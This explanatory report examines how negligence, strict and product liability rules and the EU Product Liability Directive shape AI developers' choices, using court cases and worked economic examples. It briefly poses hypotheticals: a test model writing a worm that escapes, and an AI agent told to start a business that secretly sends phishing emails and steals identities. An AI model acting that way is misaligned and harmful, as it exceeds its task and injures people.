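# How liability rules shape which capabilities AI labs choose to build

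## How the law makes AI developers pay for harm

When an artificial intelligence system injures someone, the injured person can sue the company behind it for damages. Whether the suit succeeds depends on liability rules, most of which judges and legislatures wrote for cars, medicines and machinery long before companies sold chatbots. Economists have long studied how such rules affect what manufacturers, drug companies and doctors choose to do. The same question now arises about whether the prospect of paying damages changes what AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build.

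Liability could affect three decisions that AI developers make. The first is which applications to pursue. A company willing to sell a coding assistant may hesitate to offer a companion chatbot for teenagers. The second is how to release a model. A developer can release it inside its own consumer product, through an API (a paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model on the developer's servers), or as open weights (model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter). The third is how much to spend on safety, such as testing before release or filters that block dangerous answers. Each decision changes the company's liability exposure, meaning the damages and legal costs it can expect from a given product or activity.

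Several parties can stand between a developer and an injury. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that today's leading AI systems are built around foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can serve many different applications. Downstream companies build products on the developer's model, and some sell little more than a wrapper, which adds an interface, instructions or data to a model reached through an API. The person harmed may be the product's user, but is sometimes someone who never used it. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in the deaths of a woman and her son, who killed her and then himself.

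### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Most of these suits are brought under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The victim needs no contract with the defendant, so a bystander who never accepted the terms of service can sue. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, which judges develop case by case and legislatures can amend.

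Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine. The chatbot gives her a schedule that cuts the dose too fast, she follows it, and she dies. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a California suit with similar allegations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit in which the plaintiff blames the chatbot's medical advice for a delay in seeking care before a massive pulmonary embolism. The liability rule determines what the woman's family would have to prove.

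Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The family would have to show that the developer owed the woman a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her death. Courts judging reasonable care give great weight to safety statutes and to an industry's own standards and customs, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). The lawyers would therefore argue about whether the company tested the model on questions about medicines and whether competitors' chatbots refused to write such schedules. A developer that tested carefully, installed a good filter and still let one lethal schedule through might owe nothing.

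Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care, so the family would not have to argue about care at all. American courts apply the rule in its pure form to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. A model able to carry out cyberattacks on its own might conceivably be added to the list. But courts rarely extend it, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and they typically stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left the manufacturer's hands. They are unlikely to apply it to a chatbot that answers a question about epilepsy medicine.

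Product liability rules require makers and sellers to pay for harm that their defective products cause. Under these rules, the family must show a defect, and American law recognises three kinds.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, as when one bottle in a batch has a shard of glass inside. The maker pays for the harm even if its factory was careful. If a server fault had corrupted the copy of the model that answered the woman, her family could argue that it had a manufacturing defect. That argument will seldom apply, because a chatbot's customers generally share the same model, and that model was working as built when it produced the schedule.

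A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. One test for it is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on this test. Another test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The family in the epilepsy example would point to a chatbot that declines to write tapering schedules and sends the user to her doctor.

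A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger. The family would argue that the developer should have warned users, prominently and at the right moment, that the chatbot makes dangerous mistakes about medicines.

Lawyers often call product liability strict, but it is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. In design cases, asking whether a safer design was reasonable is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat the field as a mixture whose strictness varies from state to state. Plaintiffs therefore hedge by pleading both theories. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers plead design defect and failure to warn twice each, once as strict liability and once as negligence. The label still matters at trial because a plaintiff who argues that the product was defective has less need to show what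 the engineers knew and did.

Negligence covers some harms that product liability does not. van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers, while testing a model, prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The company has sold nothing, so the victims would have to argue that it was careless. Ramakrishnan finds that product liability is similarly limited when a developer releases a model as open source, offers private access to it or uses it internally. He defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models but proposes that when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, a jury should hear the case even if the plaintiff has no further proof of carelessness. Under that change, the epilepsy family could get to trial with the schedule as their only evidence.

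Liability is harder to determine when a person uses a model to hurt someone else. Courts now tend to excuse a manufacturer if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that bad actors may misuse their models, so it is hard for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it. Even so, state courts have differed widely over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could differ similarly over AI.

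### What the Garcia ruling decided

The best-known American decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on chatbot technology. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim. On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the claims go forward.

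The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which product liability does not apply. The federal court held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than ideas or expressions within it. This was consistent with earlier rulings. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and had refused when plaintiffs blamed video games for killings, but a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a plaintiff blamed a flaw in the app for a car crash. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

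On that reasoning, the epilepsy family could not bring a product claim over a false medical statement itself. They would have to argue that the app lacked a safeguard. The distinction is blurry, because a competent lawyer can describe almost any harmful answer as a missing safeguard, and the court itself reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Still, under the decision, developers are more clearly exposed to liability for their choices about age checks, human-like manner and content controls than for their models' factual mistakes.

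The defendants also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech against every claim. The court accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech, since the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a model should count. On negligence, the court found that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, but such claims can fail later under Florida law, because a person who never read the product's label cannot blame an inadequate warning for the injury.

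The most important passage for upstream companies concerns Google, which said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the harmful defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power without which the product could not exist. Those allegations were enough for the claim to proceed at this stage, though a mere resemblance between Character.AI and technology that Google had made public would not have been. By the same logic, a developer that sells standard API access to anyone looks safer from liability than one that helps a particular customer build its product.

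The court never decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the matter.

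A ruling by one federal trial court does not bind other courts, and commentators disagree about how much this one matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practitioners' guide, treats it as confirming that courts are extending the design-centred reasoning of the social media addiction cases to stand-alone AI systems. The law professor Eric Goldman was more wary in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might end up destroying the AI industry, and the decision did not settle which.

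### American cases since Garcia

Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied, and on 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered a group of California cases to be coordinated in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause or dismiss a case involving a man who killed his mother. The Daily Journal explains that he based the decision on the overlap with the state proceedings, so it did not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

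OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It made this argument in a Florida federal court in response to three plaintiffs' suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Governments have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private parties in a single week of October. As of 1 December, families in the San Francisco litigation did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

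Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises companies facing such claims, observes that courts have adopted no generalised duty or theory of defect for AI, and that causation and proof remain central. Statutes could narrow or expand developers' liability. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, may or may not cover text that a company's own model generates, and a bill described in EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* would impose strict liability on chatbot providers. As of December 2026, an American developer has to plan for negligence claims in every state and for product liability claims in an unknown number of them.

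### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, the epilepsy family must prove that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. They need not show that the developer was careless. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to disclosure of evidence and new presumptions of defect and causation among the changes. The presumptions matter most for AI because few families could explain why a neural network produced one schedule and not another. If technical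 or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it and the company must rebut the presumption.

The directive can make several companies in a supply chain liable. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable even without fault, so a company that builds its agent on another developer's model cannot escape liability just by blaming that developer. Component makers are also liable, which can include the developer of the underlying model, though the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability also continues after the sale. Januschewsky (2026) warns small software firms in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can both trigger liability for as long as the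 maker controls the software. A developer that serves a model from its own computers keeps that control for as long as it offers the model.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. It also removes the old 500-euro threshold for property claims. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, a bank that makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes; the directive would not help those customers. The strict rule therefore affects companion apps and health chatbots far more than agents that manage savings, whose victims must rely on contracts and other national law. Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gaps, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready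 for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for a replacement.

The development risk defence, which could matter a great deal to AI companies, frees a maker from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Since new models often behave in ways their developers did not predict, the defence might excuse some of the failures that worry people most. The law firm survey in Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Finland was leaving the defence out, while drafts in Germany, Denmark and Sweden kept it, though Germany's made an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden had also deleted the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which makes the test easier for claimants to meet.

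Faegre Drinker found that by late June 2026 only Hungary had finished writing the directive into national law, and that thirteen of the 27 member states, including France, Spain and Poland, had taken no significant public step. Austria, which had no draft at that point, produced one in the autumn and took comments until 12 November. Five days before the deadline for transposing the directive, its government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky. In a country that misses the deadline, the older national rules still govern a victim's claim, because a private person generally cannot invoke a directive directly against a company.

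### How uncertainty affects investment

A developer planning a product in December 2026 therefore has to guess which liability rule will apply as well as how much harm its product will cause. That added uncertainty can change its plans even if the amount it expects to pay in damages stays the same.

Uncertainty about which liability rule courts will apply can give a developer reason to delay a product, even if launching now would be profitable on average. Suppose a health chatbot would earn $10 million before legal costs. If courts require proof of carelessness, the developer expects to pay $2 million in damages and keep $8 million. If they apply strict product liability, it expects to pay $14 million and lose $4 million. With even odds, launching now earns $2 million on average. Waiting for a ruling, and launching only if courts require proof of carelessness, earns $4 million on average,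 minus whatever the developer gives up by waiting. If it knew from the start that it would pay exactly $8 million, the average of the two amounts, it would have no reason to wait. Launching now and withdrawing after a strict ruling would not remove the risk, because courts normally apply a new ruling to earlier injuries.

These invented figures leave out competitors. If a rival would take more than $2 million of the expected profit during the wait, the company does better to launch at once. AI developers compete intensely, so the argument for delay is probably weak for their flagship models and stronger for a specialised medical or children's product that they can postpone without falling behind.

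Businesses do complain about unclear rules. Faegre Drinker describes a Brussels roundtable in March 2026 where business leaders and legal experts warned that uneven national versions of the directive would fragment the single market and increase litigation risk. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation. But companies have an interest in narrower liability, so their warnings are weak evidence that any of them has cut an investment.

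In the United States, AI developers could be guessing about their liability for a long time. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that tort suits can take years to reach a final judgment and that most viable claims settle first. They add that the threat of long litigation can push companies towards caution. Because Garcia settled, no jury in her case will decide whether a chatbot's human mannerisms are a design defect, and the next company to build a companion app will have to plan without that answer.

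## What economic theory predicts about a developer's choice of projects

Economists have a fairly clear account of how a profit-seeking developer would act if it knew which liability rule a court would apply, although they worked it out mostly with drivers, taxi firms and restaurants in mind. In that account, both negligence and strict liability give a company reason to be careful, but strict liability has more influence over which products it builds.

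The account starts from the distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) between a person's care level, which is how carefully they do something, and their activity level, which is how much of it they do, if any. Drivers take more care by keeping to the speed limit and reduce their activity by leaving the car at home.

Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian anyway. He therefore takes that care, but he has no reason to consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to drive, and may do so "on a mere whim". Under strict liability he pays for every pedestrian he injures, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. Liability affects demand for a business's services through its prices. If careful taxi firms owe nothing for the pedestrians they hit, their fares leave out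 the cost of those injuries and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises fares, which reduces demand.

In Shavell's notation, x is the care level, y is the activity level, l(x) is the expected accident loss per unit of activity, and a(x, y) is the injurer's benefit from the activity after paying for care. Society's net benefit is a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under strict liability the injurer pays y·l(x), so his net benefit equals society's and he chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the required standard maximises a(x, y) alone. Courts can partly correct this by requiring extra care, because expensive precautions also make the activity less attractive.

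For an AI developer, care includes testing a model and filtering its answers, while activity includes deciding whether to sell medical advice and to how many people.

A developer's incentive to make its product safe also depends on who gets hurt and what they know about the risk. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, a restaurant with a dirty kitchen loses business even if it is never held liable. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by cleaning its kitchen, because diners cannot tell it from the others. Chatbot users are probably closer to the diners who know only the average, since few could compare how often two models give dangerous advice. Market pressure protects bystanders even less. *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005) points out that customers can pay less for a product that may injure them, but bystanders cannot respond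 this way.

### A coding tool or a medical adviser

An invented example, with all figures in millions of dollars, shows how the rules can lead to different products. A developer has enough staff for only one project. A coding tool would earn 120 and cause expected harm of 5, where expected harm is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. A medical adviser, sold to clinics, would earn 145 and cause expected harm of 40 to patients who never dealt with the developer. It would also give outsiders benefits worth 60, for instance by catching infections before they spread, but the developer cannot charge for these benefits. A safety measure costing 20 would cut the adviser's expected harm to 5.

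The table gives the developer's profit under each rule, assuming for now that every victim sues, courts make no mistakes, lawyers cost nothing and the developer can pay any award. The last column adds outsiders' benefits to the developer's earnings and subtracts the cost of safety and all the harm.

| Project | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
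| Coding tool | 120 | 120 | 115 | 115 |
| Medical adviser with the safety measure | 125 | 125 | 120 | 180 |
| Medical adviser without the measure, although it exists | 145 | 105 | 105 | 165 |
| Medical adviser when no such measure exists | 145 | 145 | 105 | 165 |

With no liability, the developer builds the medical adviser and skips the safety measure, because the harm falls on other people.

If the measure exists, negligence and strict liability both correct this. A negligence court would find the developer careless for leaving out a measure that costs 20 and prevents 35 of harm, so the developer earns 125 with the measure and 105 without it. Under strict liability, it earns 120 from the safer adviser and 115 from the coding tool. Patients get the same product under either rule. The only difference is that patients bear the remaining 5 of harm under negligence, while the developer bears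 it under strict liability.

If no such measure exists, the developer builds different products under the two rules. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it builds the adviser and earns 145. Under strict liability it would earn only 105 from the adviser, so it builds the coding tool instead and earns 115. Society loses 50 from the switch.

That loss depends entirely on the outsiders' benefits. Without them, the adviser would be worth 105 to society and the coding tool 115, so strict liability would lead the developer to choose the better product and negligence the worse one. The two projects are equally valuable when outsiders' benefits are 10. Much of the disagreement about AI liability is about whether real products' benefits to outsiders are above or below such a threshold, which developers can't learn from sales figures.

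### How liability can both discourage and reward research

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) describes the same opposing effects of liability costs on a company's choice of what to invent. Liability works like a tax on products that injure people, so it lowers the return on inventing risky ones. It also makes research into safer designs more valuable, because a safer design reduces the tax.

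Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, put both effects into one formula. A company has an old technology, O, and can pay for research that may produce a new one, N. Each technology has an expected profit before liability, b, and a probability of injuring someone, r. H is the expected liability cost of an injury, including staff time and damage to the company's reputation. When the cost of research rises with the square of its chance of success, the company does best to choose this research effort:

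x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

A rise in H reduces research if the new technology is riskier than the old one, because the second bracket is then negative, and increases research if the new technology is safer. The formula also implies that liability matters most for projects that are close to breaking even. If the medical adviser had earned 200, the developer would have kept 160 under strict liability and would have built it with or without a safety measure. AI companies expect very large profits from their flagship models, so both liability and uncertainty about it are more likely to affect their specialised products.

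The amount of liability matters as well as its direction. In practice many victims never sue, so a strictly liable developer pays for only part of the harm it causes. In the example, the developer will buy the safety measure if it has to pay for more than about 57% of the harm, because the measure then saves it more than the 20 it costs. If the measure does not exist, the developer abandons the medical adviser only if it has to pay for more than about 71%. Between those two figures, the developer buys the measure if it exists and otherwise keeps the adviser on the market without it. The percentages come from invented numbers, but they illustrate how moderate liability could encourage useful research while heavy liability drives companies away. Viscusi and Moore report the same pattern in data on manufacturers.

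Theorists disagree about how liability affects novelty. In Viscusi and Moore's model, more liability increases research into safety and doesn't affect research into new features, provided the costs of the two are unrelated. *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) reaches a different result by assuming that customers will pay more for safer products. A safer product then sells better, which makes it worth adding new features too. But if making a product safer also makes novelty more expensive, liability can reduce novelty so much that customers end up worse off. For AI, the prediction therefore depends on whether safety work takes engineers and computing power away from new capabilities or helps to sell them, and it probably does some of both.

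Weak liability can lead a company to search for less safe designs. In *Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (1992) model research as a series of random draws, in which a strictly liable company pays to try one design after another until it finds one good enough to sell. If a safer design saves the company more in damages than it adds in production costs, the company searches until it finds a design that meets some minimum level of safety. If it saves less, the company searches for a design that is unsafe enough to be cheap to produce. An AI company in the second position might put its research into a model that costs less to run and makes more dangerous mistakes.

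In the worked example, negligence also discourages the developer from inventing the safety measure. A careful developer earns 145 from the medical adviser while no measure exists. Once somebody invents one, courts expect the developer to use it, and its profit falls by 20, to 125. Under strict liability, the invention raises the developer's best available profit from 115 to 120, so it has some reason to pay for the research. Negligence is better at getting companies to adopt known precautions than to discover new ones, unless courts also treat a failure to do safety research as careless. The model in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, shows a related reluctance to investigate a product's harms at all.

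### When the developer cannot pay

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer can pay any damages award. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order, and such a company has less to fear from liability.

Suppose the medical adviser's expected harm of 40 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 4,000. The safety measure still costs 20 and cuts the chance to 0.125%, so expected harm still falls to 5. But the developer owns only 1,000, so a court cannot take more than that. Under strict liability, a developer that skips the measure expects to pay 10 in damages (1% of 1,000), which leaves an expected profit of 135. If it buys the measure, its expected profit is 123.75. The coding tool, whose injuries are small enough for the developer to pay for in full, earns 115, so the developer builds the medical adviser and skips the measure.

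Because the developer's losses are limited, strict liability no longer leads it to avoid the risky product or to make that product safer. The safety measure would prevent 35 of expected harm but save the developer only 8.75.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. He imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, the developer might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and it would then owe no damages.

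The argument is sound, but the advantage is limited because a company can't save more by being careful than it stood to lose. In the medical example, full protection from a negligence suit is worth 10 to the developer and the measure costs 20, so the developer skips the measure under a negligence rule too.

The same limit applies to another of Ramakrishnan's examples. A developer worth $5 billion faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. This is right for the advanced programme, which costs $40 million more than the basic one and could remove an expected loss of $50 million (1% of the developer's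 $5 billion). But the comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one to remove the same $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would refuse it, even though it would reduce society's expected losses by far more than it costs.

The law could require insurance for the whole 4,000. A fair premium would be 40 without the safety measure and 5 with it, so the developer would buy the measure. But insurers would need to estimate those risks, and Ramakrishnan doubts they can for the enormous range of ways people might misuse a foundation model.

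The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes it as letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, so that a company pays while it still has the money. Suppose that minor accidents with the same cause as the disaster are ten times as likely, and that the safety measure reduces both risks in the same proportion. If a court added punitive damages of 300 for each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay a further 30 without the measure and 3.75 with it. Its profits would return to 105 and 120, the same as if it could have paid for the disaster. This works only if minor accidents come first and share the disaster's cause, which might not happen if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

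Large AI companies can pay damages for many individual deaths, so the judgment-proof problem concerns them mainly in mass disasters, which Ramakrishnan thinks could bankrupt even the richest developer. A small company that sells a health chatbot could be judgment-proof after one serious injury. These incentives also depend on how a model's developer and the companies that build on it share such losses.

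### The dispute over strict liability

In the example, strict liability did harm when no safety measure existed. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks negligence fails in the same situation, because he expects courts to ask narrow questions. When the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built a system with those capabilities at all.

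In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures arise from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. In those cases, a court applying negligence could not identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil would prefer to classify frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of such activities.

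Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence. He argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless, and courts already reason this way about other products. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court said a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Jurors hear broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of the economists' distinction between care and activity. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

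The drug case answers only part of Weil's objection. It covers products that do more harm than good, whereas a company choosing between projects may pick one that does some good but less than the alternative. In the worked example without the outsiders' benefits, the medical adviser with no safety measure is still worth 105 to society, so a court following *Lance* would not object to it. The coding tool would be worth 115, but Weil seems right on this narrower point, because no court is likely to hold a company liable for not building a better product for a different market.

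Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers capture only part of the benefits of their models. If they must pay for all the harm, they will hold back products that are worth having. In his examples, a model teaches programming to a student who uses the skill to rob a crypto wallet, and a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies. Strict liability in such cases would discourage developers from offering the teaching or the diagnosis.

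He expects the rule to affect the choice of customers as well. Some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a consumer product probably exposes a developer to more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses. Strict liability would give developers more reason to prefer business customers, while negligence would weaken that reason without removing it, since careful companies still pay lawyers and courts still make mistakes.

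Weil and Shavell answer the argument from outside benefits by proposing to subsidise those benefits. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the right response is strict liability combined with a subsidy. In the worked example, a subsidy of 60 raises the profit from the medical adviser without a safety measure from 105 to 165, which is enough for the developer to build it.

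Ramakrishnan replies that governments could hardly calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses, and that a general subsidy would not affect the decisions that matter. Suppose the medical adviser's answers to questions about drug doses earn the developer 2, benefit other people by 9 and cause 5 in harm. Society gains 6 from the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses 3 because it must pay for the harm, so it makes the model refuse to answer. A subsidy of 60 for offering a medical adviser does not change that decision, because the developer collects the 60 whether or not the adviser discusses doses. To change it, the subsidy would have to depend on the answers.

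This is a serious difficulty for strict liability when it is applied to foundation models. A taxi firm can reduce its exposure by running fewer taxis, but an AI developer can keep its product on sale and remove the answers most likely to lead to a lawsuit, whatever good they do. Project choice in AI is therefore often a choice about what an existing model will discuss. The example of the coding tool and the medical adviser leaves this out.

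Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer on flagrant misbehaviour. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort when done by a human, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction would often lead to the same result, although the developer could still try to prove that it had been careful. Neither the bill nor the proposal would automatically make a developer pay for a reasonable diagnosis that proved wrong. The bill is much milder than general strict liability, and the objection about lost benefits applies less to it.

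In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single liability rule. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. The worked example gives this view some support because the better rule changed with how much outsiders benefited. A mixture of rules would also give developers more reason to choose projects based on which rule applies to each project.

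### Familiar designs and delayed launches

Because courts give weight to industry custom when they judge negligence, liability can also favour familiar designs over better ones. Galasso and Luo cite legal scholars, including Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, who warn that large damages awards may discourage new technologies even when these could be better than customary products.

Suppose the safety measure costing 20 is customary in the industry, and the developer devises a new one that costs 19 and would cut expected harm from 5 to 2. Society would gain 4. With the customary measure, the developer is safe from liability and earns 125. With the new one, it earns 126 if courts accept the measure as reasonable care and 124 if they do not. It has a financial reason to switch only if it thinks acceptance is more likely than not. Under strict liability, custom is irrelevant, and the new measure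 raises the developer's profit from 120 to 124.

The AI industry has had little time to develop customs, and a few large companies will set most of them. If Weil is right that courts will look for well-established techniques, a small company with an unusual but safer method will have a harder time in court than one that copies the leading laboratories. A clear standard that specified results and left the method open would help the small company.

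The bias may extend beyond negligence. Viscusi argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that American courts handle uncertainty badly and so treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, even when the new product is safer overall. An AI medical adviser that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than doctors could face this harsher treatment.

Liability can also affect when a product appears. Suppose the original safety measure needs another year of research, and waiting would lose the developer 3 in earnings and outsiders 15 in benefits. Under strict liability, the developer would net 117 by waiting, 115 from the coding tool, and 105 by launching the medical adviser immediately. It therefore waits, although an immediate launch would be worth slightly more to society (165 against 162). Under negligence, it launches immediately, because omitting a measure that does not yet exist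 is not careless.

Competition again makes waiting less attractive. If rivals would take 10 of the developer's earnings during the year, waiting would leave it with only 110, and it would build the coding tool. Lin and Zhang cite Florian Baumann and Klaus Heine, who found that competitive pressure makes companies launch new products earlier than would be best for society. Some delay caused by liability could therefore be useful in an industry as competitive as AI. The delay becomes harmful when people lose more by waiting for the product than the extra year of safety work saves.

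## Models of who pays when one company builds on another's model

A clinic's AI medical adviser is often the work of several companies. One trained the foundation model, a downstream company added instructions and medical data to turn it into a product, and a doctor at the clinic acts on the answers. If the advice injures a patient, a court has to decide which of them pays. The developer could have prevented the injury by training the model better, the downstream company by testing it on medical questions, and the doctor by checking the answer.

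The organisations that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). They can also make the model more dangerous, because fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, can compromise its safety features (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, so victims may struggle to show whose decision hurt them.

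*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accidents to warn that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law doesn't hold liable will tend to invest too little in preventing it. But a company that victims can't sue may still pay for accidents through the prices it can charge.

### How a fee can move the cost

Suppose a developer charges a downstream company $10 for each patient its model advises, and the advice causes $4 of expected harm per patient. At first the downstream company pays all the damages, so using the model costs it $14 per patient. A court then rules that the developer must pay $3 of the $4. The developer raises its fee to $13, the downstream company pays the remaining $1, and the model still costs it $14. The developer still keeps $10 after damages, so neither company has a new reason to change the product.

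Fees can also give a developer a reason to improve safety when only the downstream company is liable. If better training would cut the expected harm from $4 to $1, the downstream company would pay up to $3 more for the better model. The developer gains if its share of that $3 exceeds the cost of the training.

All this works only if the companies can adjust the fee, the downstream company can tell how safe the model is, and whoever owes damages can pay them.

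### Tsoy's model of a developer and its customers

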